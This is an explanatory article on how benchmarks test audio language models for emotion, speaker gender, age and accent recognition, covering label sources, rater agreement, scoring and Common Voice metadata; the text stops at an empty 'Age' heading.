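# Benchmarks for emotion, speaker gender, age and accent recognition in audio language models

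## What these benchmarks ask of an audio language model

An audio language model combines a language model with an audio encoder so that it can answer questions about recordings in text. Benchmarks for emotion, speaker gender, age and accent recognition measure how well such a model can identify these characteristics from a few seconds of speech, even though the words may not state them. Each benchmark consists of recordings with known labels, a question and usually a short list of possible answers for each recording, and a rule for scoring the replies.

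*AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes about a thousand multiple-choice questions on speaker age. One of them is "Which age range do you believe best matches the speaker's voice?", and the options are A (teens or twenties), B (thirties or forties), C (fifties or sixties) and D (seventies or eighties). The clips come from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. Suppose a woman reads "The museum opens at nine on Saturdays" in a clip labelled "fifties", the age she gave when she recorded it. The model receives the clip, the question and the options. If it replies "C", the marking program finds that the reply matches the label, and the question earns a point. Replies of "A" and "B" would both earn nothing, although B is closer to her age. The model's accuracy is the share of questions that earn a point.

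### Four attributes of a voice

Speech researchers call properties like these paralinguistic, from the Greek *para*, "alongside". Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2013), in *Paralinguistics in speech and language*, use the term broadly, to include revealing word choices as well as tone. Work on audio language models mostly uses it more narrowly. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, use it for how someone says something and who the speaker is. In this narrower sense, a paralinguistic attribute is something a voice conveys apart from the words. The lexical content is the words themselves, everything a correct transcript would contain.

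Of the four attributes, only emotion can change from one sentence to the next. Schuller and colleagues classify emotion as a short-term state and age and gender as long-term traits. Test makers therefore usually ask about the emotion in a single utterance, which is short enough for the emotion to stay the same. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Paralinguistic speech processing* explains that distress, for example, tightens the muscles of the larynx, which raises the pitch of the voice.

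Age also alters the voice through changes in the body, most of all as the vocal tract grows in childhood and the larynx grows at puberty, and more slowly in later life. Benchmark makers divide ages into bands, but choose different boundaries. *AudioMarathon* (2025), a benchmark of long recordings, has five bands for adults, from 18–30 to 71 and over. Speakers aged 31 and 49 fall in the same band in AIR-Bench but in different bands in AudioMarathon. Pang and colleagues' VoxParadox uses the labels child, young adult, middle-aged adult and elderly adult, without specifying ages.

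For gender, the options are nearly always male and female, but what the label refers to varies. Yang and colleagues add "biologically" to the name of their gender task, while *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of bias in speech models, includes a check on "perceived gender", meaning how the speaker comes across to a listener.

Accent is the pattern of pronunciation that links a speaker to a region, a community or a first language. Of the four attributes, it is the most closely tied to language, since a dialect also has its own words and grammar, and a transcript keeps some of those. Benchmarks cover accent less consistently than the other attributes. AIR-Bench, for example, has tasks for emotion, speaker gender and age but none for accent.

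Whether a model can answer from the words alone depends partly on the recording. A sentence about museum opening hours doesn't reveal the reader's age, but "I am so happy", an example from *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026), may be enough to answer an emotion question without the tone. Some questions also leave unclear whether the model should judge the voice or the words. One emotion item in AIR-Bench reads "What emotion is at the forefront of the speaker's words?", and a model that used only the words would be following the instruction.

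Peng and colleagues sorted 92 tasks from six current benchmarks by the evidence needed to answer them. The transcript is usually enough for 36 of them. Another 30 depend on a property of the whole recording, such as speaker attributes, emotion, the acoustic scene or the number of speakers. Twelve depend on patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, and 14 are mixed. An overall score on a broad audio benchmark therefore mostly measures abilities other than recognizing speaker attributes and emotion, so anyone interested in those has to look up the individual tasks.

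### How the sound reaches the language model

Most audio language models have three parts. The audio encoder turns the sound wave into a much shorter sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe successive slices of the recording. The projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then reads the converted vectors and the written question as one sequence and generates a reply.

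Five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second is 80,000 numbers. The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns this into 250 vectors, or 50 a second. Developers often join neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence further. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe of this type, in which developers train only the projector and leave the language model unchanged. If they join every five vectors, the language model receives 50 positions of sound, followed by the question. Any information it gets about the speaker's age has to be in those 50 positions.

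Two kinds of projector are common, according to *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026). Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, two widely tested open models, use a linear projector, which applies the same simple transformation to every vector. SALMONN, an earlier model, uses a Q-Former, a small attention network that gathers information from the encoder's output into a set of learned query vectors.

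Many of these systems, including Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, use Whisper's encoder (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Where Does the Sound Go?*). This is a natural choice because an encoder trained for transcription captures words very well, and most questions people ask a machine by voice are about words. But it may make age and emotion harder to recognise. In speech recognition training, the correct output for a sentence is the same whether a child or a pensioner says it, calmly or angrily, so training rewards the encoder for ignoring the differences that questions about age or emotion depend on. Jo and colleagues tested this hypothesis by swapping encoders. The swap alone did not solve the problem, so the encoder's training is at most part of the explanation.

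Not every model follows the pattern. SALMONN pairs Whisper with a second encoder, BEATs. Audio Flamingo 2 uses an encoder trained to match audio with text descriptions. Google's open model Gemma-4 12B has no separate encoder and projects slices of the waveform directly into the language model. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the leading closed models follow the pattern, because the developers of the GPT and Gemini series publish little about how those models handle audio.

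### The cascade

The older way to let a language model answer spoken questions is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the question and an ordinary text language model reads the transcript. The language model needs no audio encoder. According to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), cascades dominated voice products until about 2024.

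A cascade passes the recogniser's mistakes on to the language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example in which the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", removing the question's clue to Canada. For these benchmarks, the more important loss is the sound of the voice, which is missing even from a perfect transcript. In the museum example, the language model would get only "The museum opens at nine on Saturdays", the question and the four age bands, so it could only guess the speaker's age. If the speaker were talking about her grandchildren, it could guess rather well from her words.

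Billa states the difference in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct label. The acoustic surplus of a task is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

The surplus is the information about the label that the audio carries beyond the transcript. It cannot be negative, because the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio. Suppose that half the speakers in a gender task are women, everyone reads neutral sentences and the voice always reveals the speaker's gender. The audio then carries one bit of information about the label and the transcript carries none, so the surplus is one bit. For the topic of a news item, the surplus is close to zero because the words contain nearly all the relevant information. Emotion in scripted dialogue lies in between, because the lines partly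 reveal the emotion.

The surplus describes what a recording makes available, which a given model may not extract. Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is near zero, an audio language model and a cascade with the same language model inside should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and that where it is large, their answers should diverge. On this account, benchmark makers can use a cascade's score to see how well a system can do from the words alone. Yang and colleagues ran a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4 alongside the audio models, and *AHELM* (2025), a broad suite from Stanford University and two partners, includes three cascades.

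### Zero-shot multiple choice

Researchers normally run these tests zero-shot, that is, without training the model on the benchmark or showing it worked examples. *AHELM* uses only this method, on the ground that the general public mostly prompts models this way. A trained classifier learns from many examples where a particular corpus draws the line between neutral and sad, whereas a zero-shot model has only the wording of the options and what it learned earlier. The model may have learned a good deal, since *AHELM* considers it highly possible that developers had already trained on public speech collections such as Common Voice.

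The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called distractors. Their number determines the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from picking at random. With k options in total, the chance level is 1/k, even if some answers are correct more often than others. It is 50% for two options and 25% for four.

| Attribute | Source of the item | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yang and colleagues | male, female | 50% |
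| Emotion | Yang and colleagues | angry, happy, sad, neutral | 25% |
| Emotion | *AHELM* | anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness, surprise | 14.3% |
| Age | Yang and colleagues | four bands of two decades | 25% |
| Age | *AudioMarathon* | five bands, 18–30 to 71 and over | 20% |
| Accent | *The Voice Behind the Words* | six accents | 16.7% |

An accuracy of 50% is chance level on a two-way gender task but twice chance on a four-way age task. Averaging over several attributes hides this difference, because the chance level of the average depends on the mix of tasks. Chance level also assumes that every reply names one of the options. A model that answers "I cannot determine that from the audio" earns no point, and enough such replies will push its score below chance.

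Yang and colleagues chose single-choice questions to make the tasks easier and to let them test many different models. A letter is much easier to mark than an open-ended reply. Asked openly about the museum clip, a model might reply "an adult woman, probably not young", and someone then has to decide whether that matches "fifties". Scores based on counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer agree poorly with human judgement. For the open-ended half of AIR-Bench, the team had GPT-4 mark each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4 could not take in audio, so it worked from a written description of the clip. Its marks shifted with the order in which it saw the reply and the reference, so the team had to mark everything twice, with the order swapped, and average the results.

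The list of options is convenient, but it reveals which attribute matters and which answers are possible, and a person talking to a voice assistant provides neither piece of information. Some tests keep the closed list but drop the answer letters. In the *AHELM* emotion item, the model must answer with one of seven emotion words, and its reply must match the label exactly.

### From trained classifiers to chat-style models

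For most of its history, automatic recognition of emotion, age and gender meant training a classifier for one corpus. Engineers measured the sound in short steps, for example every 10 milliseconds, summarised each measurement over the utterance with statistics such as the mean and variance, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from them. Results from different groups were hard to compare. Schuller, Steidl and colleagues complained in *The INTERSPEECH 2010 paralinguistic challenge* (2010) that most such tasks lacked agreed evaluation procedures, and set common ones for age in four groups, gender in three classes and the speaker's level of interest. The competition was part of a yearly series that began in 2009 at Interspeech, a large speech conference.

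SUPERB and HEAR, both from 2021, shifted attention from single tasks to general-purpose speech models. They test models trained on unlabelled audio across a wide variety of tasks, still training a small classifier for each. Dynamic-SUPERB, in 2023, gave models speech tasks as written instructions. Several benchmarks for chat-style models followed in 2024, including AIR-Bench, AudioBench, VoiceBench and SD-Eval. Much of their material came from existing datasets. AIR-Bench, for example, takes its emotion clips from IEMOCAP, a set of acted two-person scenes, and MELD, a set of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) points out that such benchmarks reuse tasks designed for models trained specifically to do them. MMAU, MMAU-Pro and MMSU then widened the range of questions to include more reasoning.

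A right answer on any of these earlier benchmarks may not show that the model used the voice at all, and newer benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 respond to this doubt. LISTEN separates the emotion in the words from the emotion in the tone. In VoxParadox, the words contradict the voice, as when a speaker who does not sound old says "At my age, you learn to embrace being old" and the model has to judge the speaker's age from the voice. *VocalGrad* (2026) tests more basic acoustic properties, such as speaking speed. Other work extends the older kind of test to more languages, as *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) does for Southeast Asia with tasks on age, gender and emotion.

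## Emotion labels and how far listeners agree on them

An emotion label can record one of three things. An intended label is the emotion a director asked an actor to express. A perceived label is the emotion people chose after hearing or watching the recording. A felt label would be the emotion the speaker had at the time, which only the speaker could report.

The intended, felt and perceived emotions can all differ for one clip. Suppose a director asks an actress to say "It's eleven o'clock" fearfully. She is mainly bored after a long day of recording, and most listeners think she sounds sad. A model that answers "sad" is correct by the perceived label but wrong by the intended and felt labels.

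*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives the label source for 35 emotion corpora in 15 languages. It lists 24 with only intended labels, nine with only perceived labels, two with both and none with felt labels. The seven corpora from podcasts, television and online video all have perceived labels, because their makers had not directed the speakers and had to rely on other people's judgement.

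Benchmark makers sometimes describe their task as if their labels recorded what speakers felt. *AHELM* defines emotion detection as detecting the user's "conscious mental state", but its test uses clips from the sitcom *Friends*, labeled by people who watched the scenes. The characters are fictional and nobody asked the actors what they felt, so the labels record only the emotions that viewers perceived.

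Few corpora allow a direct comparison between kinds of label, but the acted scenes in *IEMOCAP* (2008) offer some evidence. Busso, Bulut and colleagues asked six of their actors to label the emotions in their own improvised scenes, and compared the answers with the majority vote of outside evaluators. The actors matched the majority on 60% of turns on average, and one actress on only 44%, while the individual evaluators matched it on 79%. Part of this gap arises because the evaluators' own votes helped form the majority. The actors also knew how the recording sessions worked, so their answers are not a clean record of felt emotion.

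Synthetic speech adds a label that fits none of the three definitions. In *Spoken DialogSum* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o-mini assigned one of eight emotions to each utterance based on the text of invented dialogues. A speech synthesiser then produced the audio, with that emotion as one of its inputs. The label is close to an instruction to an actor, and the resulting speech can likewise fail to convey the intended emotion fully. The synthesiser tended to produce too little emotion in short utterances, so the team raised its settings for pitch variation and speaking rate.

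### Four corpora and their labels

Much of the test material for emotion comes from four English corpora. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses clips from all four, with one label per clip.

In IEMOCAP, ten actors worked in pairs, performing short plays from memory and improvising scenes, such as a passenger arguing with an airline about lost baggage. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) contains about 13,000 utterances from *Friends*. In *CREMA-D* (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2014), 91 actors spoke the same twelve sentences in six emotions. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) contains 267,905 short turns from podcasts and is the only one of the four without actors.

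The table compares how the teams chose one label per clip. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Corpus | Raters per clip | What the raters had | Agreement | Rule for a single label | Clips without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 3 | video with sound, and the earlier turns | kappa 0.27 | most votes, no tie | 25.4% of turns |
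| MELD | 3 | video with sound, and the transcript | kappa 0.43 | at least two of three votes | 89 utterances |
| CREMA-D | about 10 for each condition | sound, picture or both, in separate conditions | 40.9% of sound-only votes match the intended emotion | the actor's instruction, or the votes | none, if the label is the instruction |
| MSP-Podcast | at least 5 | sound only | kappa 0.41 | most votes, no tie | 18% of turns |

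The IEMOCAP team chose not to use the actors' instructions as labels, because an actor may miss the target emotion and people may interpret the same performance differently. Evaluators watched each scene in order and chose from nine emotions. They could choose several or write in their own. For the turn "Don't look at my left hand", one evaluator chose excited, another chose happy and the third chose both. The two emotions tied at two votes each, so the turn has no label, even though all three evaluators chose positive emotions. Evaluators reached a label for 66.9% of turns in the plays and 83.1% in the improvised scenes.

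A benchmark that uses a shorter list of emotions excludes more turns. About a quarter of the labelled IEMOCAP turns have the label "frustration", which is not among AIR-Bench's four options. Zhang and colleagues also keep only four emotions, as is common, which leaves 5,531 of the original 10,039 turns.

MELD's annotators gave three different answers for only 89 utterances, and the team removed these along with the 11 dialogues that contained them. One of the utterances, "I was surprised to see a kangaroo in a World War epic", received one vote each for surprise, anger and joy. But a MELD label may rest on two votes out of three, and the test set does not distinguish such a label from a unanimous one.

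CREMA-D has by far the most votes per clip. The review *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models* reports 223,260 ratings from 2,443 people. That is ten ratings for each of the 7,442 clips in each of three conditions (sound only, picture only and both).

For MSP-Podcast, raters choose one main emotion from a list of eight, or "other". The team started with crowdworkers, but around September 2021 it found signs of bots, including whole batches of clips labeled "happy". It removed 430 workers and their 44,968 annotations, and moved the work to university students, who got weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another. Even so, 48,180 speaking turns had no winning emotion.

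### Fleiss' kappa

Raters who guess will sometimes agree by chance, and more often when one answer is very common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing how often pairs of raters agree with how often they would agree if everyone picked at random, choosing each answer as often as it appears overall. It works for any fixed number of raters per item.

In one IEMOCAP scene, a woman tells a friend that she is engaged. Four turns from this scene are enough to show the calculation. Each turn has votes from three raters, so there are three pairs of raters to compare.

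| Turn | Votes | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so excited." | excited, excited, excited | 3 of 3 |
| "That is great. You look radiant." | happy, happy, excited | 1 of 3 |
| "No. Let me see." | happy, surprised, surprised | 1 of 3 |
| "Oh, no way." | happy, surprised, excited | 0 of 3 |

The observed agreement P is the average of the last column: (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.417. The twelve votes split into five for excited, four for happy and three for surprised. Two random picks from those proportions match with probability

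Pₑ = (5/12)² + (4/12)² + (3/12)² = 0.347

Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.417 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) ≈ 0.11

So the raters agree on 42% of pairs, but most of that is what chance would produce.

If we leave out "Oh, no way", the turn with no winning label, the same calculation on the other three turns gives P = 0.556, Pₑ = 0.358 and a kappa of 0.31. That is nearly triple the kappa for all four turns, although no rater changed an answer.

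Kappa depends on whether it is computed over all clips or only those that kept a label. For IEMOCAP, it is 0.27 over all turns and 0.40 over the labelled ones. Poria and colleagues compare their 0.43 for MELD with 0.4 for IEMOCAP, which covers only the labelled turns. The gap between the two corpora is much wider over all turns.

The list of emotions also affects kappa. In IEMOCAP, merging happy with excited and grouping fear, disgust and surprise as "other" raised kappa over all turns from 0.27 to 0.35.

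In MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.41 for the whole corpus, 0.29 for the second of its three test sets and 0.51 for the third. (The paper calls the statistic Cohen's kappa in a table and Fleiss' kappa in the text. Fleiss' is probably meant, because Cohen's is for two raters.) The second set contains all usable turns from 117 podcasts, taken without searching for emotional ones. Nearly half of these turns are neutral, and neutral speech tends to divide raters. The third set has 400 turns for each of eight emotions, and the team attributes its higher kappa to this balance. But the set also contains no turns on which raters failed to agree, which by itself raises kappa, as the engagement scene shows.

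### Labels from video, questions about sound

Emotion benchmarks usually give a model only the audio of one utterance, but the people who labelled it may have had much more information. *Stimulus Modality Matters* points out that IEMOCAP's evaluators watched video, while MSP-Podcast's raters only listened. It treats as an open question which kind of label suits a system that only receives speech.

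In one utterance from MELD, a character says "Great, now he is waving back" in a flat tone, with a frown, and the label is disgust. The words alone suggest joy. The flat tone is compatible with disgust, but also with boredom or no particular emotion, and the frown narrows it down. Suppose a test had a hundred clips that sounded like this one, and annotators had labelled half of them disgust and half neutral because of the speaker's face. A system with only the audio could not expect to get more than about 50 right. In terms of Billa's information measure, the audio carries less information than the label contains.

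Earlier turns have a similar effect. In the engagement scene, the friend's first line is a 0.9-second "What?" The evaluators had just watched the woman build up to her news, but they still split between happy, surprised and excited. About 42% of MELD's utterances have fewer than five words, and an "okay" or a "yeah" can express very different emotions depending on what came before. The MSP-Podcast team guarded against this by excluding turns under 2.75 seconds or five words, which makes its clips fairer test items for a listener without context.

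How much video adds to sound depends on the emotion. Cao and colleagues found that people need both to recognise disgust and fear accurately, while either one can be enough for anger and happiness. MELD offers weaker evidence that audio and video help. An earlier team labelled the same dialogues from transcripts alone and reached a kappa of 0.34, while MELD's annotators, who saw the video, reached 0.43. Poria and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the added audio and video help. However, the earlier team used five crowdworkers per utterance and MELD used three trained graduate students, so the change of annotators may explain some of the increase.

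### What listeners can hear in a voice

CREMA-D is the best of the four for measuring human accuracy, because people rated the same clips with and without video. Raters who only heard the clips picked the intended emotion 40.9% of the time (chance is 16.7%), compared with 58.2% for those who saw silent video and 63.6% for those who had both. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* also gives 40.9% for audio alone, and describes the raters as aged 18 to 89.

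Models have already passed listeners' 41%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio matched the intended emotion on 65.3% of CREMA-D clips zero-shot, and on 91.1% after training on clips from other CREMA-D actors. The recordings evidently contain cues to the intended emotion that ordinary listeners miss or do not connect with the right emotion.

A score of 65% may not mean that Qwen2-Audio hears emotion better than people do. Its developers have not disclosed its training data, so it may have been trained on these clips. The human figure is an average over single votes from untrained people, and the most common answer in a panel of ten would probably score higher, as long as the wrong votes were spread over several emotions. A model can also earn points for answers that would be of little use in conversation. If an actor was supposed to sound disgusted but all ten listeners heard a neutral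 voice, the model is still marked correct for answering "disgust".

When labels record the emotion that listeners perceive, disagreement among raters limits the accuracy to expect from a model. In IEMOCAP, an individual evaluator's vote matched the winning label 72% of the time, averaged over the emotions. This figure overstates agreement, because it covers only turns that had a winner and the evaluator's own vote counted towards it. A model with fewer clues than the evaluators could still match the winning labels in such a corpus much more often than an evaluator does, because the winning label is less noisy than any single vote, but such a score is a reason to check for leaked test data.

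### Scoring against the votes

If three of five listeners call a clip angry and two call it frustrated, the usual practice is to store only "angry". According to *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), storing only the majority label loses the minority answers, the winning margin and any ties, which need an extra rule.

The majority label can also change from one panel to another. If 60% of all listeners would call the clip angry and 40% frustrated, a new panel of five would still produce a majority for frustrated about 32% of the time. A model that answered "frustrated" could therefore be marked right or wrong for the same clip, depending on the panel.

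The rule for combining listeners' votes also affects which clips are kept. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a dissertation, compares three such rules. A majority rule keeps a clip if one emotion has more than half the votes. A plurality rule requires only that one emotion has more votes than any other, so two votes for angry and one each for three other emotions would be enough. An all-inclusive rule keeps every clip, even those with a tie. According to the dissertation, nobody had previously tested emotion recognisers on the clips without a consensus, which are the hardest.

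The alternative is to keep the votes as a distribution, often called a soft label. For the clip above, it is 0.6 angry, 0.4 frustrated and 0 for everything else. The model must also output a distribution. One simple way to compare the two is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It equals the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. With four options (angry, frustrated, sad and neutral), five models might score as follows.

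| Model's answer | One-label score | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% angry, 40% frustrated | 1 | 0 |
| 100% angry | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40% angry, 60% frustrated | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100% frustrated | 0 | 0.6 |
| 100% neutral | 0 | 1 |

One-label scoring treats the last three answers as equally wrong. It also ranks the confident "angry" above the 40–60 split, whereas the distance ranks the split higher. The better ranking depends on the purpose. Someone building a system that must choose one response to an irritated caller may care mostly about the top answer, but the distance is more informative for judging whether a model's answers match what people hear.

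Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to audio language models. Only five of their 35 corpora publish the individual votes (CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and two in Mandarin), so the comparison is limited to those. They obtain a distribution in two ways. They ask the model for a probability for each emotion, and they separately put the question in five wordings and count the answers as if they were five listeners' votes. If the program cannot read an answer, it divides that vote equally among the emotions. With four emotions, three answers of "angry", one of "frustrated" and one unreadable answer give probabilities of 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. They report several distance measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an emotion that any listener chose.

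They tested Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and concluded that the models trail trained classifiers on single labels but align with the spread of human opinion in a way the classifiers do not. There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The reasons a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt may differ from the reasons people disagree. The rule for unreadable replies can also favor a model that gives no usable answer. In the example above, a model whose replies were all unreadable would get 0.25 for each emotion and a distance of 0.5, which is better than a confident "frustrated" and only slightly worse than a confident "angry".

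Evidence from language models used as annotators suggests the opposite. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison by Inoshita and colleagues across several emotion corpora, in which the models reliably found the most common human label but did not reproduce the pattern of human uncertainty. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhang and colleagues compare their models with classifiers, while Inoshita and colleagues compare theirs with people.

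Soft labels are limited by the number of votes behind them. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* uses five votes per clip, which give only a rough estimate of how listeners in general would divide, and it does not claim more than that. A distance of 0.2 on one clip amounts to a single vote, so differences this small are meaningful only when averaged over many clips.

### Are a few categories enough?

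A more basic objection is that emotions do not fall into a few separate kinds. The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that a continuous space with many dimensions describes emotional experience better. If they are right, making raters choose from a short list loses some of what they perceived, and a soft label cannot recover it because it can only mix the emotions on the list. *Mapping vocal emotion*, a study of vocal bursts such as laughs and sighs, used 30 emotion categories and a separate survey in which people answered in their own words.

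The podcast ratings give the objection some support. When raters chose "other" as the main emotion, they most often typed "confused", "excited" and "concerned". Raters also marked every emotion they heard from a longer list of 16, and apart from the main emotion, they most often chose concern, amusement and frustration. Turns with the same main label can also sound very different, as cold and hot anger do.

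Besides emotion labels, IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast have ratings of valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). These ratings can separate cold anger from hot, but listeners disagree on them too. In MSP-Podcast, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.51 for valence, 0.44 for arousal and 0.39 for dominance.

Another option is to let raters mark several emotions and keep all the marks. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) proposes soft labels and matching measures for this case. The engaged woman's "Don't look at my left hand" would then keep both happy and excited, each marked by two of the three evaluators, instead of being discarded as a tie.

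Short lists of emotion labels have a practical defence. The IEMOCAP team noted that longer lists describe speech better but lower agreement, and a multiple-choice question needs options that differ clearly enough for one to be right. The eight MSP-Podcast categories seem to cover most of what raters wanted to say, since "other" won the vote on only 1.4% of turns. That figure probably makes the list look more complete than it is, though, because people given a set of answers tend to pick one of them.

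## Gender, age and accent labels from Common Voice

Unlike emotion labels, labels for gender, age and accent usually come from the speaker. Many come from the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice, the source of AIR-Bench's age clips. Speakers know their own age better than any listener does, but nobody checks the labels, many speakers leave them blank, and some labels describe things that a voice does not reveal.

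### How a clip gets in

Common Voice volunteers read displayed sentences aloud on the website and submit the recordings in groups of at least five. They don't need an account, but those who create one can add their age, gender and accent to a profile, where each field is optional. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for one English release, gives the intended use as training and evaluating speech recognisers, so using the recordings to benchmark recognition of speaker traits is a secondary use.

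Common Voice English 25.0 contains 2,574,404 clips from 99,724 speakers, and the average clip lasts 5.3 seconds. Nearly 93% of its sentences come from Wikipedia, for example "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." The text of a sentence like this contains almost no information about the reader, so a cascade, which passes only a transcript to the language model, would have little to go on. This makes the collection suitable for questions that a model should answer from the voice.

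Other volunteers then listen to each clip and vote on a single question, whether the speaker read the displayed sentence accurately. According to *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026), two votes in favour put a clip in the validated set and two against put it in a separate set of rejected clips. Under Mozilla's *Contribution Guidelines*, reviewers should reject clips with missing or added words, noise that hides part of the sentence, a second person speaking distinct words, singing or a computer-generated voice. The guidelines include no instruction to compare the voice with the speaker's profile.

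Mozilla tells reviewers not to reject a clip because the speaker's accent differs from their own. That is sensible for a speech recogniser that should work for everyone, but it means that "validated" only covers the transcript. A clip would pass just as easily if the speaker had selected "forties" instead of "fifties" by mistake.

### Blank profiles

The share of missing labels depends heavily on whether one counts clips or speakers. These are the figures for English 25.0.

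| Field | Clips without an entry | Speakers without an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38.9% | 78.1% |
| Age | 35.7% | 76.8% |

Speakers who entered a gender in their profile recorded about 72 clips each, and those who did not recorded about 13. Three fifths of the clips therefore have a gender label, but they come from only about a fifth of the speakers.

Common Voice English 23.0 has 2,541,751 clips from 98,579 speakers. According to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, 39% of the clips have no gender label and 36% have no age label. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports the same percentages for this release as shares of speakers, but they are almost certainly shares of clips. The team removed speakers with missing or unusable labels and those with only one clip, which left 11,209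 speakers, or 11% of the original number.

The speaker count is unreliable. Common Voice identifies each speaker by a client ID, and according to the forum thread *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, someone who records without logging in gets a new ID every session. A person who records in ten such sessions can therefore count as ten speakers, all with blank profiles. The true share of people who gave no gender is probably lower than 78%, though we can't calculate from the datasheet how much lower.

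Some codes also have more than one label. The rows of Mozilla's gender table for English 25.0 add up to 102,008 speakers, 2,284 more than the release contains, and the rows of the age table add up to 2,538 more. The simplest explanation is that some people recorded clips before they filled in their profile and others afterwards. Some may also have changed an entry or shared an account. A builder should check that the labels on all the clips under a code agree before trusting them.

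Gender labels vary widely between languages. According to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* for German, 58% of clips are labelled male, 8% are labelled female and 34% have no gender label. In the Pashto version of the same release, 98% of speakers gave no gender, and Rahman and ur Rehman conclude that the collection cannot support tests that depend on gender.

By the next release, three months later, the Pashto collection had grown from 147 to 2,769 hours. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) found that 42% of its clips had no gender label, 58% were labelled female and only 0.26% were labelled male. The team then listened to 300 randomly chosen unlabelled clips without knowing anything about the speakers, and many sounded male. They treat this as an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests that women and men left the field blank at different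 rates. If so, the labelled clips are not a fair sample of the collection.

### Gender

Common Voice used to offer three gender options: female, male and other. In January 2024, Mozilla introduced six in *Expanding gender options on Common Voice*: female/feminine, male/masculine, intersex, transgender, non-binary and "don't wish to say". It also renamed the field "Sex or Gender". Mozilla describes the tags as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and asks people to choose the one that feels most natural to them.

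Few people have chosen the added options. English 25.0 has 11 speakers under "transgender" and 17 under "non-binary", compared with 18,513 under "male, masculine" and 5,531 under "female, feminine". Benchmark makers usually drop the small groups, as Olijslager and colleagues did. The count for "transgender" does not show how many transgender people took part, since a trans woman may well have chosen "female, feminine". Even after the small groups are dropped, some speakers' labels may therefore not match their sex at birth.

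The label may thus record sex, gender identity or simply the option that seemed closest. According to *Beyond the binary* (2024), a paper on gender in speech technology, nobody can determine a person's gender accurately from their voice, and the only way to know is to ask. Common Voice does ask, so its label may be right even when every listener would guess otherwise. For the same reason, it is an imperfect answer key for a listening test. If a woman with a very low voice is labelled "female, feminine" and a model answers "male", the model has given the wrong gender but may have described the sound of the voice as most listeners would.

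Benchmark builders can limit this problem by wording the question to match the label. "Which gender did this speaker report?" matches it, though it sounds odd. "Does this voice sound male or female?" calls for a listener's judgement, which Common Voice does not collect. A question about biological sex, the term AIR-Bench uses in naming its gender task, does not match a field that mixes sex with gender.

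Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) chose 150 Common Voice clips for *You Have a Face for Radio*, a study of how faces affect speech recognition, and deliberately did not balance them by gender. They argue that gender does not strictly determine the range of human voices, because language, upbringing and personal choice also shape a voice. Ignoring the gender label also let them keep good recordings from people who had left it blank.

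Most benchmark makers want a gender task, and most speakers' gender labels will match how they sound. The mismatches matter when scores are near the top. If 2% of labels differ from what listeners hear, a model whose answers always match the listeners' judgments will score 98%. A model that scores 99.5% may be recognising something other than the cues listeners use, such as individual speakers from its training data.

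### Age

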